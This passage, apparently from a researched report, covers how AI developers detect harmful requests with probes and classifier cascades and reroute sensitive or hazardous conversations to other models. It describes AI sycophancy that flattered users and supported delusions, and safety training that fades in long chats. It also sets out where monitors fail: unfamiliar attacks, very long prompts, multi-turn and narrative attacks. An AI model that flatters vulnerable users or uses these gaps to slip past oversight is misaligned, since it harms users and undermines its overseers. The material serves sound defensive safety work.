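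McKenzie and colleagues tested this approach on "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's answer could cause significant harm, such as those about medical advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using conversations written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, the best probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that need around a million times more compute.

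When the researchers allowed only 1% of low-stakes conversations to trigger a false alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither should be used alone if a false alarm directly affects the user. The probes caught a much larger share at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which could be acceptable in a first filter.

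But escalating that much traffic limits the saving. In one test, a language model with eight billion weights checked only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the cascade performed as well as the language model checking everything. Since the probe takes almost no compute, the formula gives a 2.5-fold saving, in line with the two- to threefold saving that McKenzie and colleagues report. With their strongest language model, the cascade used much less compute and approached the model's accuracy but didn't exceed it.

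Their rule for choosing uncertain cases wouldn't carry over directly to a public chatbot. They escalated the conversations with scores closest to the median, which makes sense when half the test conversations are high-stakes. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the median falls among harmless conversations, so a developer would have to look for uncertain cases at much higher scores.

The probe also made some rather silly mistakes. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also rate prompts promoting "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its accuracy.

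A cascade can also run inside the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and stop there if its answer is confident. Otherwise, they add a term that depends on pairs of activations, then one that depends on groups of three, and so on. They train one term at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe still works if it stops early. The cascade performed about as well as computing every term for every request, but used only slightly more weights on average than the linear probe. But all the stages use the same activations, so the later ones have no new information about the request.

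### Cheap first stages outside the model

A company that buys access to someone else's model usually can't read its activations, so it needs an external first stage. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, paired a small classifier of 147 million weights with YuFeng-XGuard, a safety model of eight billion. They measured quality with F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On harmful prompts in many languages, the cascade gave these results:

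| Share sent to the large model | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2 |
| 43% | 77.4 |
| 62% | 81.1 |
| All | 85.8 |

Sending 43% of prompts to the large model achieved 57% of the possible improvement. That is only somewhat better than choosing prompts at random. The small classifier isn't especially good at predicting which prompts it will get wrong.

The saving in time can also be small. When Minko and colleagues timed requests one by one, the small classifier took 0.020 seconds and the large model 0.051. The formula gives an average of 0.042 seconds when 43% of prompts are escalated and about 0.052 seconds when 62% are, which is slightly longer than using the large model for every prompt. The small classifier can process many requests at once, so a busy service might save more time than this.

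Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tried an even cheaper first stage. Their system, GuardChain, starts with a filter for fixed text patterns. It then uses a classifier based on word and character frequencies, which runs on an ordinary processor. Only prompts that are still uncertain go to a small neural network on a graphics processor, the more expensive hardware that most safety classifiers need. On attacks like those in its training data, the second stage classified 80% of prompts with almost no loss of accuracy. The full system cost as little as one-fifth as much as running the neural network on every prompt.

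The results were much worse on attacks from five sources that the researchers had kept out of training. The word-based classifier confidently labelled 72% of these attacks as harmless, so they were never escalated. Its score depends on vocabulary, and it gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it scores unfamiliar attacks as harmless rather than uncertain.

Sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to the neural network raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, which is still poor. Majhi and colleagues conclude that adjusting thresholds won't solve this problem. A developer also can't detect the problem by watching the escalation rate, because confident mistakes don't raise it.

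The low-compute classifiers had one clear advantage on garbled prompts. When the researchers added misspellings, swapped characters and invisible symbols, the best of these classifiers beat a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model by more than 26 percentage points in F1.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind encountered another kind of unfamiliar input when it built probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of code.

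A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless code around the request lowered the average. One probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to act as a classifier.

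| Test | Probe averaging the whole prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model worked into a narrative missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
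| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

A different probe trained on long prompts worked about as well overall, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting them, to try about 2,500 probe designs, the best of which was about as good as the selected probe.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Flash in a cascade. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They report that such a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The saving would be smaller if every prompt cost the same to check, but prompts in these tests ranged from a single question to about a million tokens, so the cost depends heavily on which prompts the probe sends to Flash.

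The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The margins of error overlap for most settings, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. The result also depends on their decision to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A developer who worried more about missed attacks might choose a different cascade.

Google used these findings to put probes into its public Gemini products. The researchers say their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In the narrative test, the probe missed 42% of attacks, and Flash, the more expensive second stage, missed 21%.

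## Sending distressed or emotional conversations to a more careful model

The classifiers described so far mostly stop dangerous answers, but in September 2025 OpenAI began using a router in ChatGPT to send distressed users' messages to a more careful model than the one they had chosen. Users objected, and many of them had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a history of sycophancy.

### GPT-4o's flattery and the April 2025 rollback

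On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

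OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' approval.

OpenAI first corrected GPT-4o without retraining it. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. A rollback is fast because the older weights already exist, but it can't make a model better than its earlier version. GPT-4o's reputation for pleasing people outlasted the rollback, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

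### GPT-4o's return and the deaths reported in August

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but paying subscribers protested and soon got it back. According to OpenAI (2026), some wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reports that some users spoke of having lost a boyfriend or girlfriend.

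GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of a day during the launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

The same month, news outlets reported several deaths involving ChatGPT users. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* describes two cases. A 16-year-old boy in California died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In the second case, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had appeared to support his paranoid delusions. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) adds the case of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help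 with a suicide note. ChatGPT didn't encourage her to kill herself, but it also didn't alert anyone, which a human therapist would have had to do.

These accounts don't establish how much ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths. In February 2026, a court combined several mental-health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

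In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards. The effects of safety training can fade during a long conversation, so ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but break its own rules many messages later. The classifiers that block harmful answers had also let some through, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

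The same post reports that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. So OpenAI was offering subscribers a model it had found to be worse in a crisis. OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o, withdraw it again or stop using it for these conversations.

### How the router chooses a model

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. It would extend the router introduced with GPT-5 to make this switch when the system detected signs of acute distress.

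The router switches models one message at a time. If a user chatting with GPT-4o about work writes that they can't see a reason to go on, the router sends that message to the reasoning model. If the user later asks for a pasta recipe, GPT-4o can answer again. The router also considers the context of the conversation, so a message may trigger a switch without being alarming by itself.

OpenAI chose reasoning models because it trains them with deliberative alignment, which teaches them to work through written safety guidelines before they answer. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether routing would make a difference, but noted that reasoning models were far less likely to reinforce dangerous beliefs on the Spiral-Bench test.

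Even a perfect detector of distress would miss some of the harm a flattering model can do. In its August post, OpenAI imagines a user who has gone two nights without sleep and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. This person is in danger but doesn't sound distressed, and a chatbot could make things worse by playing along. OpenAI planned to handle such cases by updating GPT-5 itself.

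### Users discover the switches

Users noticed the router before OpenAI announced that it was running. In *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), a user dates the first switches to the night of 25 September and complains that ChatGPT still displayed the name of the model the user had selected.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 built to handle them with extra care.

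Turley's description covers far more than acute distress. It doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation, but few readers of the announcement would have concluded that ordinary sadness could trigger a switch. Heise found it unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger one.

Several users tried to identify what triggers a switch between models, but their findings remain unconfirmed. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reports that Tibor Blaho, who reverse-engineers AI products, saw ChatGPT switch models when conversations turned to depression, sadness or loneliness. The messages went to models labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" or "gpt-5-a-t-mini". The Decoder reports that "gpt-5-a-t-mini" seemed to receive requests that might be illegal.

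*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges using technical data that appeared to show which model wrote each answer. A plain request to "distil" the previous reply stayed with GPT-5. A similar request that began with praise and called the chatbot "Nexus", the tester's name for it, went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concluded that the router reacted to any personal relationship with the chatbot.

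This evidence is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. The exchanges came from one person's tests, and the two requests differed in both the praise and the name. They may also have come at different points in the conversation. Lex's examples do suggest that harmless affection could sometimes trigger a switch. Whether that was an error depends on what OpenAI meant by "emotional", which Turley didn't define.

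### Complaints about notice, age and tone

Turley responded to the complaint about secrecy by saying that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This does little to help people who don't already suspect a switch, and it is less transparent than Altman had promised in August. A visible notice might make someone in crisis feel that they had said something wrong. That would be a reasonable argument for discretion, but Turley didn't make it in his statement.

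Adults also complained that OpenAI was treating them like children. The timing probably added to the complaints, since Beebom reported the router alongside ChatGPT's new parental controls. Altman had also written in mid-September about treating adult users like adults. OpenAI repeated that principle in January 2026, when it was working on a version of ChatGPT for adults and had begun predicting which users were under 18. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers could be overly cautious or preachy.

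Age prediction only partly resolves this complaint. It could spare adults restrictions meant for teenagers, but the router's stated purpose was to help people in distress, and adults can be in distress too. The stronger objection is that OpenAI extended the router to emotional topics in general, where an adult may not need special care.

Others disliked the sudden change of voice. Turley replied that switches were temporary and resembled the existing practice of sending difficult questions to reasoning models. The comparison is weaker for a conversation about loneliness, because someone who chose GPT-4o for its warmth loses that warmth when they may want it most. But the warmth was hard to separate from the tendency to please users that made GPT-4o risky in such conversations.

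### Retraining GPT-5 for the same conversations

OpenAI was meanwhile retraining GPT-5 to respond better to distressed users. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and some rated answers from different models. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and used them to train the model and measure the results. The new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, began reaching users on 3 October.

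OpenAI reported three kinds of improvement:

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers on hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable answers on an automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
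| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated scores improved the most but are the least representative. OpenAI built its new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. On the self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

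The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but they depend on OpenAI's own definition of a good answer and on its ability to find rare conversations. OpenAI observed the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm while introducing both the improved model and additional safeguards, so the fall reflects more than retraining, and the router may have contributed.

The clinicians rated over 1,800 answers and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings are the most useful for judging the router because they compare the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They suggest that sending a hard conversation from GPT-4o to the new model would make an undesired answer 39% to 52% less likely. The overall benefit would be smaller because the router would miss some of these conversations. If it caught 80% of them, undesired answers would fall by about 31% to 42%. Retraining doesn't depend on detection, since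 the improved model answers every message sent to it.

The retraining did little visible damage elsewhere. In the addendum, scores improved in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content and fell slightly in the other, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The safety training may have caused this small loss of performance, although chance may explain some of it.

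OpenAI then made the retrained model the router's main destination. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October state that GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did and could answer faster. Sensitive messages would go to Instant if the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. The notes give no scores to support the claim that Instant matched Thinking, and the addendum compares only two versions of Instant.

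With this change, a distressed person using GPT-4o could benefit from GPT-5's new training through the router, without OpenAI having to retrain GPT-4o as well. But GPT-4o still answered whenever the router failed to detect a problem.

### Missing figures on accuracy and outcomes

OpenAI's announcement of the router, its October results and the addendum give no figures for the router's accuracy, such as the share of distressed messages it missed or the share of harmless messages it switched to another model. They also don't report how often it switched models overall.

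The October results show why wrong switches are hard to avoid. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, about as rare as the harmful requests in the earlier threshold table. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would make about 22 wrong switches for every correct one. Wrong switches are less disruptive than refusals, because users still get an answer, but they may annoy many more people than the router helps.

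Conversations with signs of a mental health crisis are rare but involve many people. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives a total of roughly 800 million users, which would make these groups about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

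OpenAI's results also cover only the quality of answers, which is easier to measure than what happened to these people afterwards, such as whether they called a helpline or felt safer the next day. A careful answer could help someone seek treatment, but it could also make an attached user feel rejected, or teach them to hide their distress so that GPT-4o would keep answering. Ratings of individual answers can't show which of these happened.

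### GPT-4o's retirement and the router since then

GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT behind the router for about four and a half months. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone. If that figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying subscribers who could select it.

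GPT-4o remained available to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI had described the router as a ChatGPT feature, so it presumably didn't cover other companies' products built on the model.

OpenAI's later work has relied more on training and on giving the model better information. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for example, describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. They help because a request that looks harmless today may look very different if the user talked about suicide yesterday. A router that considered only the current conversation would face the same problem.

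In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training raised the rate of safe answers from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The conversations were simulated and high-risk, so the figures don't show how often the summaries help real users. In everyday conversations, testers had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

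OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults name someone they trust, whom the company can alert in a crisis.

It is unclear whether the safety router still operates. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (October 2025) listed it among the company's safeguards, but the release notes mention no further changes to it through August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a 2026 help page, describes automatic switching to a reasoning model for complex tasks and explains how to turn it off, but doesn't mention switching for distress.

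## Sending hazardous technical requests to a less capable model

Unlike OpenAI's distress router, the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have used to handle requests about hacking and hazardous biology send flagged requests to a less capable model. If that model offers little uplift, it can answer them, so the system doesn't have to refuse.

### When a weaker answer beats a refusal

A short calculation shows when this is a good trade. Suppose q is the share of requests that are harmful, m is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. W is the average harm done when a harmful user gets the weaker model, and B is the value of the weaker model's answer to a harmless user. Compared with refusing every flagged request, fallback has two effects per request:

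extra harm = (1 − m) × q × W

value saved = f × (1 − q) × B

Requests that the classifier misses go to the stronger model under either policy, so they cancel out.

In the earlier example of a million requests, a classifier at its middle threshold flagged 340 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. Let one unit be the value of the stronger model's answer to a harmless user, and suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 0.7 units. Compared with refusal, fallback gives harmless users 1,400 units of value. If the weaker model does W = 2 units of harm per harmful user, fallback also adds 680 units of harm, so it beats refusal by 720 units. These values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on W. The last column below gives the value of W above which refusal is the better policy.

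| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Value saved by fallback | Break-even W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 240 | 200 | 140 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 340 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 392 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 35.7 |

Fallback is most useful when the classifier has a wide safety margin, because then nearly everyone it flags is harmless. It also makes a wide margin easier to afford. Suppose the stronger model would do 200 units of harm per harmful user. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 52 more harmful requests, which prevents 10,400 units of harm. It also flags 18,000 more harmless requests. If the system refuses them, their senders lose 18,000 units, and the change isn't worth it. With fallback they lose only 5,400, and it is. (The weaker model's help to the 52 harmful users adds back 104 units of harm.)

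For the worst harms, refusing is still better than sending the request to a less capable model. If even occasional help with a nerve agent could kill thousands of people, no realistic number of false alarms would justify answering. Anthropic's newer models therefore keep the older classifiers that block a narrow set of chemical and biological weapons requests, and use fallback for a much wider range of related requests.

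For other harms, W may be close to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI have used fallback models that the public could already choose, so an attacker could have used the weaker model directly. Fallback then adds harm only if the switch itself helps the attacker, for example because the weaker model can build on work the stronger one has done.

### One set of weights under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests on certain subjects and send them to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted.

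The classifiers cover four areas:

- cybersecurity, especially writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and carrying out the other steps of an attack
- most requests about biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means copying Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers
- some of the work of building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them

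The biology restriction is far broader than the rules about mustard gas in the first constitutional classifiers. Anthropic says it was no longer sure a narrow block was enough, partly because models had become better at laboratory science. For example, Mythos 5 was better than models built for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers need this skill to design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 quickly with overly broad safeguards and narrow them later.

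According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This is reassuring for the average user, but it is weak evidence of how often fallback affects biologists or security researchers, whose work falls mostly within the flagged areas. The figure also doesn't give the flag rate for individual requests, because one session can contain many.

### How much weaker the fallback model is

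Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, with Opus 4.8:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw that crashes fully updated software (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turning such a flaw into at least a basic tool for attack (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
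| Average steps completed towards a full exploit, out of 16 (ExploitBench) | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Writing a working exploit for the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws, so fallback withholds very little on that task. In the Firefox test, each model received a set of known crashes and had to turn one into a program that could steal a secret file. Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so fallback makes a large difference to an attacker who needs a working exploit.

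Opus 4.8 can do some offensive work. It wrote 22 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, in a test that left out some of Firefox's normal defences. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed about 60% of the time. Some crashes are probably much easier to exploit than others, which would make repeated attempts less useful.

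Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5 on these tests. It argues that the classifiers fire so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also ran cyber tests in which the system blocked flagged requests instead of rerouting them, and Fable 5 made no progress, so the turns before a flag probably achieve little on their own. Neither result measures how well Opus 4.8 does when it takes over after 27 turns of a stronger model's work, as it would in the product. The tests also didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers.

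### The current rules for Claude

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, give the rules as they stood in autumn 2026:

| Model the user chose | Offensive hacking | Hazardous biology and chemistry | Building advanced language models | Distillation |
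|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Anthropic can use Opus 5 as the fallback for biology because it judges the model less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to new biological dangers. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of attempts in the Firefox test, compared with 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. The fallback model for hacking has therefore stayed the same while the models above it have improved, so a security engineer flagged by mistake now loses more capability than in June.

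Anthropic has narrowed some restrictions in response. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of software that programmers write. Its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Defenders usually have their own software's source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are also about equally good at finding flaws, so blocking source code searches on Fable 5.1 would withhold little beyond what Opus 5 already offers.

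On Opus 5 and 5.5, the distillation classifiers block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, such as a request to repeat it word for word. Anthropic doesn't explain why it doesn't send these requests to a weaker model. Perhaps B is small because few legitimate users need a verbatim transcript, and perhaps the weaker model's reasoning would still be worth copying. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

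A message, a file or a search result can trigger a switch. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, whereas ChatGPT's distress router switched one message at a time. After the user changes back, the flagged material may trigger another switch because it is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message, but this may not help if the trigger came from a web page that Claude found by itself.

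### Fallback for outside developers

Companies that build products on Claude connect to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but the API blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback. The API still returns 200, the code for a successful request, along with a stop reason that marks the refusal. A program that checks only the code may therefore treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

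*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how fallback worked when Fable 5 launched. Developers had to include the fallback setting in every request, because no setting covered a whole account. A product could easily have fallback in its main chat window but not behind its "try again" button. If several AI agents were working on a task together, only the one whose request was blocked moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

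When a classifier stopped an answer partway through, the automatic system kept the text already written, and Opus 4.8 continued from there. This saves harmless users from starting again, but it also gives harmful users the start of the stronger model's answer and perhaps its plan. W could therefore be somewhat higher than one would estimate from tests of Opus 4.8 alone. Bricken and colleagues report no measurements of this effect.

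At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that the classifier blocked before any output. By September, it was charging for such requests in biology, distillation and language-model development, to discourage coordinated attacks on the classifiers. It chose these areas because they had the fewest false positives. Hacking requests blocked before any output remain free, which suggests that the hacking classifiers still produce more false positives.

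### How fallback changes the assistant's behaviour

A less capable model is not necessarily better behaved. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested this with an automated audit, in which other AI models put an assistant through risky scenarios and Anthropic scores it for misbehaviour such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. The comparison used about 720 investigations for each of two systems:

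| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | All | All except those for hacking |
| After a flag | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 takes over | The model can't continue |

Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on several measures, including the overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models, which are less aligned than Fable 5.1 and behave somewhat worse when they take over. Anthropic had seen the same effect with Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 helped slightly more with forbidden hacking because it had no hacking classifiers.

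The test doesn't isolate the effect of fallback, because the two systems also differed in their classifiers. Part of the difference may also come from letting the conversation continue, since a model that can't continue has fewer chances to misbehave. Anthropic adds that scores this low mostly measure how readily a model gives slight help, and that the weaker models have less dangerous help to give.

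The side effect may grow over time. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8, so switching between them changed behaviour little. Mythos 5.1 then improved on Mythos 5, but flagged hacking requests still went to Opus 4.8. A developer that relies on an old model as a fallback must accept its faults or keep retraining it.

### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI had tried a similar system four months before Fable 5. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

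GPT-5.2 may not have been much weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2. But the card lists no GPT-5.2 result for four of the attacks, and the 47% appears to count them as failures. In the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in ten and GPT-5.2 in seven.

Tests by the security company Irregular, reported in the same card, show no advantage at all for the newer model:

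| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may have put GPT-5.3-Codex at a disadvantage. Even so, the evidence that rerouting withheld much uplift is far weaker for Codex than for Fable 5. If the two models were nearly equal in capability, rerouting did little to stop an attacker, though wrongly flagged users also lost less.

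OpenAI also made many of its routing decisions for whole accounts instead of single requests. It argued that the risk comes from long operations whose individual steps may look ordinary, so it tracked each account's suspicious activity over time. This can expose an attacker who spreads an operation over hundreds of small requests. But someone who occasionally tests security tools could also be sent to the less capable model for unrelated programming. OpenAI acknowledged that it might reroute legitimate users by mistake, and planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests.

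For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced this rerouting with a delay. When Codex flags a request to Sol or Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6, it runs an additional automated check while the user waits. If the answer is safe, the user gets it from the model they chose; otherwise, Codex withholds it. Users who don't want to wait may be able to retry with Luna, a faster but less capable version, but Codex doesn't switch them to it without telling them.

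In the earlier calculation, a harmless user who passes the check gets the full unit of value instead of 0.7, minus the value lost by waiting. A harmful user who fails it gets nothing unless they turn to Luna. The delay is therefore better than automatic fallback if the second check is accurate. If it wrongly rejects many people, they may be worse off than under the old system.

OpenAI still uses account-level checks. If a user sends many requests that look risky, it may temporarily check everything they send to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology.

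The specialist hacking models have stricter rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, the more dangerous level. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access, and requests then return an error instead of going to a weaker model. A company that doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier may lose access for all of them. These rules apply only to the API, and Codex has its own safeguards.

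### Trusted access

Some requests don't show what the sender intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from a thief who has stolen the code. A better classifier can't reliably tell the two apart if they use the same words. Trusted access programmes therefore consider who is asking.

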